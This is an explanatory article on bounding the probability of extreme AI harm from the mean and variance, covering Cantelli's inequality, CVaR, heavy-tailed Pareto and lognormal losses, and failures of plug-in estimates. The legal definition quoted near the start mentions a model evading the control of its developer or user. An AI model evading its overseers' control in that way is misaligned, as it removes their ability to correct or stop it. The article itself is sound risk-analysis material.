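# Bounding heavy-tailed AI harms from their mean and variance

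## What is a two-moment safety bound, and what makes a harm distribution heavy-tailed?

A two-moment safety bound is an upper limit on extreme harm, computed from the mean (average) of a system's harms and their variance (how widely they scatter around that average). Both are "moments" of the harm distribution, and the bound can be computed without knowing the distribution's shape. This matters for AI systems because very serious harm is rare and evaluators usually have little data about it. But the method requires a finite variance, and the variance may be infinite when a few events cause most of the damage.

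### A threshold written into law

For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 51 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, according to the bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

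So the law specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no numerical threshold for its likelihood, leaving developers to interpret "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this as a bargain in which companies produce the evidence and public bodies check it. In November 2026, the Governor of California proposed going further, with state baseline standards and mandatory independent testing (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

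Few AI developers now state a probability of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that safety engineering traditionally describes risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy. These thresholds are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for giving little detail on how the developer judges severity and probability, and calls for explicit estimates of both. A two-moment bound is one candidate for the probability estimate.

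### Harm per what?

The harm variable X is the non-negative amount of harm from one unit of use, and t is the threshold. The bound is meant to limit the tail probability, P(X > t). Anyone estimating that probability first has to choose a scale for the harm and a unit of use, and both choices change the answer.

SB 53 measures harm in people and in dollars, so it has two harm variables, each with its own threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people may tolerate quite different levels of risk depending on whether they measure harm by lives lost or by quality of life.

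The unit in SB 53 is the incident. A developer's test data are more often per query or per agent task (a job that an AI system carries out over many steps), and a regulator may want a figure per year. If one query in a billion leads to a disaster, a billion queries a day means about one disaster a day. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for continual monitoring of AI risk, handles the conversion by dividing a total allowed failure probability equally among the steps of a deployment and three components of risk. With a total of 1% over 100 steps, each component is allowed a failure probability of about 1 in 30,000 at each step.

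Mixing up units also distorts averages. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates agents that can do harm several times in one episode, and compares the true average harm per episode with the result of a simpler formula meant for rare harms. The two agree when harmful actions are rare, but the true average is 1.58 times the formula's result when an episode contains one harmful action on average.

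### Scores, probabilities and losses

AI safety researchers use the word "harm" for at least three different measurements, and only one of them can have an infinite variance.

A harm score is a rating that a human or a model gives an output, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as the scale allows). The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean. It is finite because no score can be more than 1 away from the mean, and it is at most 0.25, which occurs when half of the outputs score 0 and half score 1. But because the scale is bounded, the top score covers both dangerous instructions that nobody follows and ones that kill thousands of people.

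The probability that a given query produces a harmful output is different from a score. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive bounds on a similar probability, that of an action violating a safety specification in a particular context, so that a guardrail can reject the action beforehand. This probability may be very uneven across queries, nearly zero for most and high for a few. But it still lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is bounded, as a score's is.

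Another quantity is the size of the resulting loss, in dollars, injuries or deaths, which has no fixed upper limit. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a toy model in which the loss is zero while some property of the AI system stays below a critical value, and can become extremely large once the property crosses that value. Insurers care about the size of the loss because they pay for it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think the most severe losses are getting worse, and cite the move from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

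A small variance of harm scores in a safety test is therefore no evidence that the variance of losses is small. If the variance of losses is infinite, it stays infinite however rare the incidents are. For example, if only one query in a million causes any loss, the mean loss per query is a million times smaller than the mean loss per incident, but an infinite variance per incident still means an infinite variance per query.

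### Mean, variance and the worst case

The mean, μ = E[X], is the long-run average of X over many units of use. The variance is σ² = E[(X − μ)²], and its square root σ is the standard deviation. Two very different systems can have the same mean and variance, so a third and fourth term are needed.

The tail probability counts how often harm passes the threshold but ignores by how much. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, takes size into account. CVaR at level β is the average harm in the worst fraction β of cases:

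CVaR_β(X) = E[X | X ≥ q], where P(X > q) = β.

This form assumes that X varies continuously, as it does in the example below. A limit on CVaR is stricter than a limit on the tail probability. If the worst 1% of cases average no more than t, then X exceeds t at most 1% of the time. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses this relation to train software agents that must keep the probability of a large cost low.

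An ambiguity set is the set of distributions that someone regards as possible. When only the mean and variance are available, it contains every distribution that has them:

𝒫 = {P : E_P[X] = μ and Var_P(X) = σ²}.

The analyst then looks for the worst member of the set and reports its harm. Choosing actions by this rule is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They warn that very different distributions can share the same moments. For instance, a fair coin toss between 0.63 and 2.37 has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, but another distribution with the same mean and variance exceeds 2.37 about 7.5% of the time and has no upper limit.

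For the tail probability, the worst case over this set has a simple form, which goes by the name of Cantelli's inequality. For any λ > 0,

P(X ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²).

Setting λ = t − μ applies the inequality to a threshold t above the mean. The inequality holds for every distribution with a finite mean and variance, and, as Tangri and Calliess note, no tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. Control engineers use it for its generality. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives from it a safety condition for systems whose random disturbances have a known mean and variance but an unknown distribution.

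### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) defines this formally as the condition that, for every rate s > 0, the ratio of P(X > t) to e^(−st) has no upper bound as t increases. The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is the standard contrast. According to *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026), a million Gaussian observations are unlikely to include even one that is more than five standard deviations above the mean.

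The main heavy-tailed case is the power law, P(X > t) ≈ t^(−α), where a lower tail index α means a heavier tail. Some writers instead use the shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α for power laws. The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian, is also heavy-tailed, but it is not a power law and its variance is always finite. A heavy-tailed distribution can therefore have finite variance, and a two-moment bound fails outright only when the variance is infinite.

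The running example is the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. If the smallest possible loss is 1 unit, then P(X > t) = t^(−α) for every t of at least 1, where α is the tail index. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the mean as α/(α − 1), provided α is above 1, and the variance as α/((α − 1)²(α − 2)), provided α is above 2. The example uses two tail indices, 3 and 1.5. The lower value is plausible, since the same text cites an older suggestion of 1.5 for fire losses and 2.5 for motor liability.

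For the average of the worst cases, *Epistemic Throughput* (2026), a paper on inference under limited attention, works out a Pareto formula that in the present notation reads CVaR_β = (α/(α − 1)) β^(−1/α). Putting in the two indices gives these figures:

| | Tail index 3 | Tail index 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape parameter ξ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 3 |
| Variance | 0.75 | infinite |
| Chance of a loss above 10 units | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 32 |
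| Chance of a loss above 1,000 units | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 32,000 |
| CVaR at level 1% | 7.0 | 65 |
| Share of all harm from the worst 1% of cases | 4.6% | 22% |

The version with index 3 is the distribution compared with the coin toss above. It is heavy-tailed despite its small variance, with about 5,000 in a million observations lying more than five standard deviations above the mean. The means of the two versions differ only by a factor of two. If one unit is a million dollars of property damage from one incident, the SB 53 threshold is 1,000 units. With 10,000 incidents a year, the version with index 3 would cross that threshold about once in 100,000 years, and the version with index 1.5 about once in three years. The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* makes the general point that rare and highly extreme events can dominate the expected impact.

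Why is the variance infinite with index 1.5? It depends on the average of X², so the question is how much losses of each size add to that average. Go from losses of one size to losses ten times as large. They are about 32 times rarer, but their squares are 100 times larger, so each tenfold band of sizes adds about three times as much as the band below it. The sum never settles. In symbols, losses up to a level M contribute

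∫₁^M x² · 1.5x^(−2.5) dx = 3(√M − 1),

which grows without limit as M does. With index 3, losses ten times as large are 1,000 times rarer, each band adds a tenth as much as the one below, and the average of X² settles at 3. Subtracting the squared mean, 2.25, leaves the variance of 0.75. The mean survives in both versions because it depends on X and not on X²: with index 1.5, losses ten times larger but 32 times rarer add less and less. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) gives the range in which a Pareto variable has a finite mean and an infinite variance as α above 1 and up to 2, or equivalently ξ from 1/2 to just below 1.

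Real losses are finite, since nobody can lose more than there is, and any ceiling on losses makes the variance finite. But that variance is uninformative because it depends almost entirely on where the analyst puts the ceiling. With index 1.5, the variance is about 4,000 if every loss above a million units counts as exactly a million, and about 40,000 if the ceiling is 100 million units.

### Valid and useful

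An upper bound is valid if the true value does not exceed it, and useful if it is low enough to settle the decision at hand. For example, 100% is a valid upper bound on the probability of any disaster, but it is too high to be useful.

For the version with index 3 and the threshold of 1,000 units, Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding the threshold at 0.75/(0.75 + 998.5²), or about 1 in 1.3 million per incident. The true probability is 1 in a billion, so the bound is valid but roughly 750 times too high. A regulator who accepts one chance in a million per incident can approve the system using this bound, but one who requires at most one in a hundred million cannot, even though the true probability is a tenth of that limit.

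With a tail index of 1.5, the variance is infinite, so the inequality no longer applies as stated. As σ² grows without limit, the right-hand side approaches 1, which is again a useless bound. A more worrying possibility is that an analyst who doesn't know the index might apply the formula anyway. Any finite set of recorded losses has a finite sample variance, so the formula can give a small probability even when the true variance is infinite.

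## What does a known mean and variance guarantee about extreme harm?

Knowing the mean and variance of harm gives an upper bound on the probability of extreme harm. For a threshold t far above the mean, the probability of exceeding t is at most about σ²/t², so raising the threshold tenfold lowers the bound a hundredfold. For most distributions, the bound is much higher than the actual probability, and the ratio between them grows with the threshold. The bound also assumes that the mean and variance are known exactly, with no estimation error.

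### A proof of Cantelli's inequality

Cantelli's inequality follows from a simpler result, Markov's inequality. If a quantity Z is never negative, then for every a > 0,

P(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[Z]/a.

If losses average 3 units, at most 3% of them can be 100 units or more, because otherwise those losses alone would bring the average above 3. Markov's inequality gives this bound without using the variance. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the inequality needs only a finite mean.

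To bring the variance in, apply Markov's inequality to a square. Let Y = X − μ be the deviation from the mean, which has mean 0 and variance σ², and let u be any positive number. Whenever Y is at least λ, (Y + u)² is at least (λ + u)². So

P(Y ≥ λ) ≤ P((Y + u)² ≥ (λ + u)²) ≤ E[(Y + u)²]/(λ + u)² = (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)².

The last step uses E[Y] = 0. The bound holds for every u and is smallest at u = σ²/λ, where it equals σ²/(σ² + λ²). This result is known as Cantelli's inequality. Setting u = 0 gives the weaker bound σ²/λ², known as Chebyshev's inequality.

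The first step is only an inequality because a very negative Y also makes the square large. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a test of language models on textbook proofs, includes a proof by Anthropic's Claude that wrongly uses an equals sign there, but the conclusion still follows.

### The distribution that reaches the bound

No cleverer proof can improve on this using the mean and variance alone, since there is a distribution for which the bound is exact. Markov's step loses nothing only if (Y + u)² is always either 0 or (λ + u)². That leaves two possible values of Y, −σ²/λ and λ. *The Variance of Thought* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, gives the probabilities. In terms of harm, they are:

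- X = μ + λ with probability σ²/(σ² + λ²);
- X = μ − σ²/λ otherwise.

The Pareto loss with tail index 3 has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. For a threshold of 100 units, λ (the threshold minus the mean) is 98.5, and the bound is 0.75/(0.75 + 98.5²), which is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 13,000. The distribution that reaches this bound has a loss of exactly 100 units in about one of every 13,000 incidents and 1.49 units in the rest. The Pareto loss reaches 100 units with probability one in a million, so the bound is about 77 times the true probability.

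Real harms are unlikely to follow that distribution, but an analyst who has only the mean and variance cannot rule it out. The worst case also depends on the threshold, so a different distribution reaches the bound at 1,000 units.

### Harm cannot be negative

Cantelli's inequality allows X to take any real value, but harm cannot be negative. This constraint improves the bound only when t is below μ + σ²/μ. At those thresholds, the smaller of the two losses in Cantelli's worst-case distribution is negative, so harm cannot have that distribution. The best possible bound is then Markov's inequality applied directly to harm, P(X ≥ t) ≤ μ/t.

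With a tail index of 3, Markov's inequality gives a tighter bound than Cantelli's only below 2 units. At 1.8 units, Markov's bound is 83% and Cantelli's is 89%, while the true probability is 17%. At 100 units, the worst case for Cantelli's bound has two possible losses, both positive, so requiring harm to be nonnegative doesn't tighten the bound. Markov's bound is 1.5% at that level, almost 200 times Cantelli's.

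At high thresholds, it matters more whether the inequality is applied to queries or to incidents. Suppose one query in a million causes an incident. The variance per query is then about 3 millionths, and Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that a query causes a loss of 100 units or more to 3 in 10 billion, which is 300 times the true probability. Applying the inequality to incidents and then dividing by a million gives a bound about four times lower. The per-query bound is looser because the per-query variance also includes the difference between an ordinary incident and no incident. So if the frequency of incidents is known, it is better to account for it separately.

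### The average of the worst cases

A similar result limits CVaR, the average harm in the worst fraction β of cases. Given the mean and variance, the highest possible value is

worst-case CVaR_β = μ + σ√((1 − β)/β).

To see why, let I equal 1 in the worst fraction β of cases and 0 in the rest. CVaR exceeds the mean by E[(X − μ)(I − β)]/β. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expectation is at most the product of the root mean squares of X − μ and I − β, which are σ and √(β(1 − β)). Dividing by β gives the formula. A two-point distribution with probability β on the larger loss attains this bound.

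In that distribution the worst cases are all the same size, so their average equals the smallest of them. Kuhn and colleagues therefore find that worst-case CVaR has the same formula as worst-case value-at-risk, the level that harm exceeds with probability at most β. A regulator who knows only the mean and variance can thus demand a limit on CVaR, normally the stricter requirement, and it will be no harder to meet than the same limit on value-at-risk.

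For the Pareto loss with index 3, the figures are:

| Worst fraction β | Standard deviations above the mean | Worst-case CVaR | True CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 29 | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 868 | 150 |

The CVaR bound is quite good at moderate levels, and at 0.1% it is slightly less than twice the true value. At one in a million it is still less than six times too high, while the bound on the probability of harm exceeding 100 units, an equally rare event, is 77 times too high. The CVaR error looks smaller because CVaR measures the size of the harm, and for a power law a modest change in size corresponds to a large change in probability.

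### The expected excess over a level

An insurer that pays only the part of a loss above some level k needs to know the expected excess, E[(X − k)⁺], where (X − k)⁺ means X − k if that is positive and 0 if it is not. Scarf's bound of 1958 is

E[(X − k)⁺] ≤ ½(√(σ² + (k − μ)²) − (k − μ)).

The proof uses the fact that (X − k)⁺ is half the sum of |X − k| and X − k. The average of (X − k)² is σ² + (k − μ)², so the average of |X − k| is at most √(σ² + (k − μ)²). It reaches this limit if X is always the same distance from k, so the worst case is again a two-point distribution, with one loss below k and the other equally far above it.

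For a loss with the mean and variance of the Pareto loss with index 3, the worst-case expected excess over k = 100 is 0.0019 units per incident. In that worst case, the loss is either about 1.5 or 198.5 units, and the larger loss occurs once in 52,000 incidents. The Pareto loss's true expected excess is 0.00005 units. If a unit is a million dollars, an insurer relying on the bound would set aside $1,900 per incident to cover an expected cost of $50.

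### One calculation behind all three bounds

In moment-based DRO, these results are versions of a single problem: find the highest average of a function ℓ(X) over all distributions with the given mean and variance. The analyst chooses ℓ so that this average is the quantity of interest. For the tail probability, ℓ(X) is 1 when X is at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and for the expected excess it is (X − k)⁺.

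Infinitely many distributions share a given mean and variance, so nobody can check them one by one. Kuhn and colleagues instead bound the average of ℓ(x) using a quadratic a + bx + cx² that is nowhere below ℓ(x). The quadratic's average is a + bμ + c(μ² + σ²) for every distribution in the ambiguity set, because it depends only on the first two moments. It is therefore an upper bound on the average of ℓ(x) across the whole set, and the quadratic with the lowest average gives the best bound. The proof of Cantelli's inequality used such a quadratic, which is 0 at the smaller of the two losses and 1 at the threshold. The CVaR formula also fits this method, since Kuhn and colleagues derive it from Scarf's bound.

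The method extends to several kinds of harm, such as the two in SB 53. An analyst can bound the probability of crossing at least one threshold by applying Cantelli's inequality to each harm and adding the results. Kuhn and colleagues bound the probability of crossing both thresholds by 1/(1 + Δ²). Here Δ is the distance from the mean to the region where both thresholds are crossed, after rescaling the harms so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

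The same worst case settles Scarf's stock-ordering problem, in which a newsvendor loses the cost of every unsold copy. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, write the solution in terms of η, the share of the selling price that is profit. Except when η is so low that ordering nothing is best, the newsvendor should order

μ + (σ/2)(2η − 1)/√(η(1 − η)).

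Suppose demand has mean 50 and variance 50. With η at 95%, the newsvendor orders about 65 copies, close to the 62 that would be best if demand were Gaussian. With η at 99.9%, when running out is far worse than having copies left over, the newsvendor orders 162 copies, compared with 72 for Gaussian demand. So the choice of distribution hardly matters for everyday decisions but matters a great deal when the aim is to meet demand 999 times in 1,000.

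### How fast the slack grows

Call the ratio of the bound to the true tail probability the slack. For a threshold far above the mean, Cantelli's bound is close to σ²/t², and for the Pareto distribution the truth is t^(−α). Dividing one by the other gives

slack ≈ σ² t^(α − 2).

With index 3 the slack is about 0.75t, so it grows in proportion to the threshold. The exact figures for four tail indices are:

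| Tail index | Variance | Slack at 100 units | Slack at 1,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | 17.4 | 29 | 35 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 23 | 71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 77 | 752 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 2,300 | 220,000 |

The bound is loose because many different distributions can have the same variance. In the Pareto distribution with index 3, losses above 100 units contribute only 1% of the average of X², and nearly all the rest comes from much smaller losses. But the variance alone does not show this, so the bound must also hold if almost all the variance comes from rare losses of exactly 100 units.

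The bound is looser for lighter tails. For a Gaussian distribution, the slack grows faster than any power of t and is already more than 100,000 at five standard deviations above the mean. The slack grows most slowly when the tail index is just above 2, but at an index of 2 the variance becomes infinite and the bound no longer applies.

### A rule suited to a tail index of 2

Critics object that two-point distributions are unrealistic. Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye, who worry that a decision based on such a worst case may perform poorly under more likely distributions. Das and colleagues reply that the newsvendor acts on the order quantity, not the worst-case distribution, and that Scarf's order quantity is exactly optimal for a more natural distribution with a heavy tail.

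The argument starts from Scarf's bound as a function of the level k. For any single distribution, the expected excess falls as k rises, and the rate at which it falls is the tail probability P(X > k). So the slope of Scarf's bound can be read as the tail probability of some new distribution, X*:

P(X* > k) = ½(1 − (k − μ)/√((k − μ)² + σ²)).

This holds for k of at least E[X²]/(2μ), and the remaining probability is at zero. At every level, the expected excess of X* equals the worst case over the ambiguity set. So a newsvendor who believes demand follows X* orders the same amount as one who knows only the mean and variance, whatever the prices.

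For large k the formula is close to σ²/(4k²), a power law with tail index 2. The variance of X* is therefore infinite, even though every distribution in the ambiguity set has a finite one. Das and colleagues identify X* as a Student-t distribution with parameter 2 whose lower values are replaced by zero. When the mean and variance are those of the Pareto loss with index 3, X* is zero a quarter of the time and otherwise at least 1 unit. It exceeds 100 units about once in 52,000 incidents, while the Pareto loss does so once in a million.

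Using a two-moment rule therefore amounts to planning for a tail index of 2. Cantelli's bound on the probability of exceeding a threshold t also falls like 1/t². This is cautious if the true index is 3. If the true index is 1.5, the tail probability eventually exceeds any multiple of 1/t², so a rule that assumes a finite variance will underestimate the risk at high enough thresholds.

Das and colleagues also tested the rule when the assumed model was wrong. They mixed a small amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into a standard one, such as the exponential or the lognormal. When shortages were very costly, the robust order did better than the order that was optimal for the standard distribution, even when the heavy-tailed share was small. This is some evidence for using a two-moment rule when an analyst suspects a heavy tail but cannot describe it. Das and colleagues also generalise the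 result to a known mean and a known average of X^a for any a above 1, where the matching tail index is a. Choosing a below 2 avoids the need for a finite variance.

### Where AI researchers get the mean and variance

Recent AI papers apply these bounds to quantities whose means and variances come from different sources. The safest case is a quantity that cannot exceed 1. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) studies methods that output a set of answers containing the right one with, say, 95% probability on average. These methods may fail much more often on some inputs than on others. Since the failure rate on any input lies between 0 and 1, a mean of 5% limits its variance across inputs to at most 0.0475.

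With that limit alone, Markov's inequality guarantees a success rate of at least 50% on nine inputs in ten, while Cantelli's inequality guarantees only 30%. But Colombo estimated variances of about 0.01 on four data sets, and a variance of 0.01 raises Cantelli's guarantee to 65%. Measuring the variance therefore improves the guarantee here, and the variance cannot be infinite.

Another option is to calculate the moments from a model of the system. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a drone flight as a chain of phases with known transition probabilities, and obtains the moments of its energy use by solving linear equations. The mean is 7.51 and the standard deviation is 4.91. Cantelli's inequality then guarantees only that at least half of all flights use less than 12.42, which is one standard deviation above the mean.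 It gives the same guarantee of one half at that distance for any system. The paper therefore matches further moments to approximate the whole distribution. The calculated moments are exact for the model, but applying them to a real drone assumes that the model describes it accurately.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* compares Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities on a simulated four-legged robot walking down a corridor while random Gaussian pushes move it sideways. A safety filter changes the robot's commands as little as possible while keeping the risk of failure at each step below 10%. The filter based on Markov's inequality, which uses the mean and a known upper limit on the safety margin, ran out of permissible commands when the pushes reached a standard deviation of 0.03. The filter based on Cantelli's inequality, which uses the mean and variance, did not run out until 0.16.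 The researchers set the size of the pushes themselves, so they knew the moments.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses the worst-case CVaR to check a neural network against every input distribution with a given mean and covariance. The check is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that has efficient solvers. One experiment used a small network that classified images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Kishida computed the mean and covariance of the images of the digit 6, generated inputs from six families of distributions with the same mean and covariance, and recorded the score for "6" minus the highest other score.

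In the worst 20% of cases, the average margin was between 3.8 and 6.5 for five of the families, including the Gaussian, the lognormal and a power law. For Student-t inputs it was −0.09, and the network misclassified 5.7% of them. This seems inconsistent with a method meant to cover every distribution with the given moments, and Kishida does not explain the discrepancy. It may have arisen because a finite sample from a heavy-tailed distribution can have a rather different covariance from the intended one. The test is also mild, because at a level of 20% the worst-case CVaR is only two standard deviations above the mean, while a guarantee about the worst case in a million would need a thousand.

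Tangri and Calliess build Cantelli's inequality into training. Their method, Canary, trains a software agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the probability of a total cost above some limit at or below 2%. By Cantelli's inequality, it is enough for the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. They compared Canary with four other methods on three simulated tasks, running each 30 times:

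| Task | Violation rate with Canary | Canary runs at or below 2% | Runs at or below 2% with a CVaR-based rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot running on a limited battery | 0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Navigating around hazards | 1.1% | 87% | 87% |
| Crossing an icy grid | 1.6% | 87% | 53% |

The caution reduced Canary's reward on the battery task to 81, compared with 123 for the CVaR-based method and 1,321 for a method with no safety constraint.

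The inequality did not itself guarantee these results. On the first two tasks, every run ended with the cost limit too close to the mean to satisfy Cantelli's condition. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on the battery task and 5.0 on the navigation task. At those distances, the inequality guarantees violation rates of at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were lower because the bound is loose. A Gaussian model with the same mean and variance underestimates the violation rate on the battery task by a factor of about two million.

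Tangri and Calliess assume that costs are bounded when they prove limits on how far the agent can break the constraint during training. They also argue that a condition based on the mean and variance is easier to estimate than one based on rare violations, because every episode contributes to the estimate. This argument requires the average fourth power of the cost to be finite and not too large relative to the square of its average squared value. A power law can meet this condition only if its tail index is above 4, so the Pareto loss with index 3 would fail it even though its variance is finite.

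## Does the guarantee survive when the mean and variance are estimated?

In general it does not. Putting a sample mean and variance into Cantelli's inequality gives a plug-in bound, which is too low if the sample is missing the losses that make up most of the variance, as can happen even when the true variance is finite. A modified inequality holds for estimated moments, but with N recorded losses it never bounds the probability below 1/(N + 1). A smaller bound requires an assumption about the tail that the data cannot confirm.

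### When the variance is infinite

Suppose an analyst records n losses from a power law with tail index α below 2. The analyst uses the sample mean m and sample variance s² to bound the probability of a loss above t by s²/(s² + (t − m)²).

To see how large s² is when the true variance is infinite, start with the largest loss. On average, n·M^(−α) of the losses exceed a level M. This number is 1 when M = n^(1/α), so the largest loss is of roughly that size. With α below 2, the few largest losses supply most of the sum of squares, which is therefore about n^(2/α). Dividing by n gives

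s² ≈ C n^(2/α − 1).

The factor C is random, and it keeps varying from sample to sample however large n is. For t far above the mean, the bound is close to s²/t² and the true probability is t^(−α). The bound is therefore below the truth when

C n^(2/α − 1)/t² < t^(−α), or equivalently t > C^(1/(2 − α)) n^(1/α).

The plug-in bound fails once t passes the scale of the largest loss in the sample, up to a random constant factor. The formula is Cantelli's inequality applied to the recorded losses, each with weight 1/n, so it correctly limits the fraction of recorded losses above t. Beyond the largest recorded loss, the bound is an extrapolation that falls like 1/t², while the true tail falls more slowly.

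For the Pareto loss with index 1.5 and 1,000 recorded incidents, n^(1/α) is 100 units. The median sample variance is about 40, and four samples in five have a variance between about 15 and 250. A variance of 40 leads to these figures:

| Threshold (units) | True probability | Plug-in bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 240 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2.5 million |
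| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 25 billion |

Here the bound drops below the true value at about 1,600 units, so the random constant is 16. At 10,000 units, nearly four-fifths of samples give a bound that is too low.

More data moves the crossover outwards but also loosens the bound. With a million incidents, the sample variance is typically about 480, which gives a bound of about 1 in 2,000 at 1,000 units. This bound is valid, but it is 15 times the true probability, and it rises towards 1 as the analyst collects more incidents.

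### A failure mode missing from the sample

The plug-in bound can also fail when losses have a fixed maximum. Suppose one query in a hundred causes a loss of 10 units and almost all the others cause none. These ordinary losses have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. The system also has a rare failure that causes a loss of 1,000 units with probability 10⁻⁵.

If a developer tests 100,000 queries, the probability that the failure mode never occurs is (1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000, or 37%. When it doesn't occur, the sample variance is about 1, and the plug-in bound on the probability of a loss of 1,000 units is about 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true probability.

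The failure mode adds 10⁻⁵ × 1,000² = 10 to the variance, for a total of about 11. With the true moments, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, only just above the true probability. If the failure occurs once in the test, the sample variance is also about 11 and the plug-in bound is about right. The whole error therefore comes from the 37% of tests in which the failure mode doesn't appear, and the developer has no reason to suspect from those tests that it exists.

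Rarer and larger failures make the error worse. If the loss is 10,000 units and its probability is one in a million, 90% of such tests miss it. When a test misses it, the bound on the probability of a loss that large is 10⁻⁸, a hundred times too low. Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation of a positive random variable*, makes the general point that n observations can never rule out, or even make improbable, an extreme value with a probability of 1/n².

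### A finite variance that most samples underestimate

The mean, variance and all higher moments of a lognormal loss are finite, so Cantelli's inequality applies to it at every threshold. If the logarithm of the loss has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the median loss is 1 unit, the mean is 90 and the variance is about 66 million.

That variance comes almost entirely from losses that no realistic test would contain. Weighting each loss by its square shows which losses contribute most to the average of X². On the log scale, this weighting shifts the bell curve upwards by twice its variance, which is 18, or six standard deviations. Half of the average of X² therefore comes from losses above e^18, or 66 million units, which have a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The largest loss in a sample of 100,000 incidents is typically far smaller than that. Losses up to the size exceeded on average once in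 100,000 incidents contribute only 4% of the average of X².

With 1,000 incidents, the sample variance is typically about 300,000, less than a hundredth of its true value. The plug-in bound on the probability of a loss of at least a million units is then about 1 in 3 million, while the true probability is about 1 in 500,000. With the true variance, the bound would be 1 in 15,000.

*Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* finds the same effect in sums. When the log-variance is large, sums of lognormal variables behave like sums from a very heavy-tailed distribution in small samples, and only slowly come to behave like sums from a narrow distribution as the sample grows. An analyst with a sample of ordinary size might therefore gain little from knowing that the variance is finite.

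### An inequality for estimated moments

Saw, Yang and Mo published a version of Chebyshev's inequality in 1984 that uses the sample mean and variance and remains true. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, simplify it and extend it to several variables. Let m and s² be the mean and variance of N recorded losses, with N − 1 as the divisor in the variance, and let X_{N+1} be the next loss. If s is not zero, then for every λ > 0,

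P(|X_{N+1} − m| ≥ λs) ≤ (1/(N + 1)) ⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nλ²)/(N²λ²)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number.

The proof counts outliers among all N + 1 losses, including the next one. A loss is an outlier if it lies at least λ standard deviations from the mean of the other N, with the standard deviation also computed from those N. The only assumption is that the losses are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The next loss is then as likely to be an outlier as any other, so its probability of being one is the expected number of outliers divided by N + 1.

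It remains to limit the number of outliers. Let d be the distance of one loss from the pooled mean, and let Q be the sum of all N + 1 squared distances. Taking that loss out of the pool has two effects:

- its distance from the mean of the others is (N + 1)d/N, slightly more than d;
- the sum of squares of the others around their own mean is Q − (N + 1)d²/N.

Putting both into the definition of an outlier and solving for d² gives

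d² ≥ Q · N²λ²/((N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nλ²)).

So every outlier accounts for at least this share of Q. The shares add up to 1, so the number of outliers is at most the reciprocal of the minimum share, rounded down, which is the number in the inequality.

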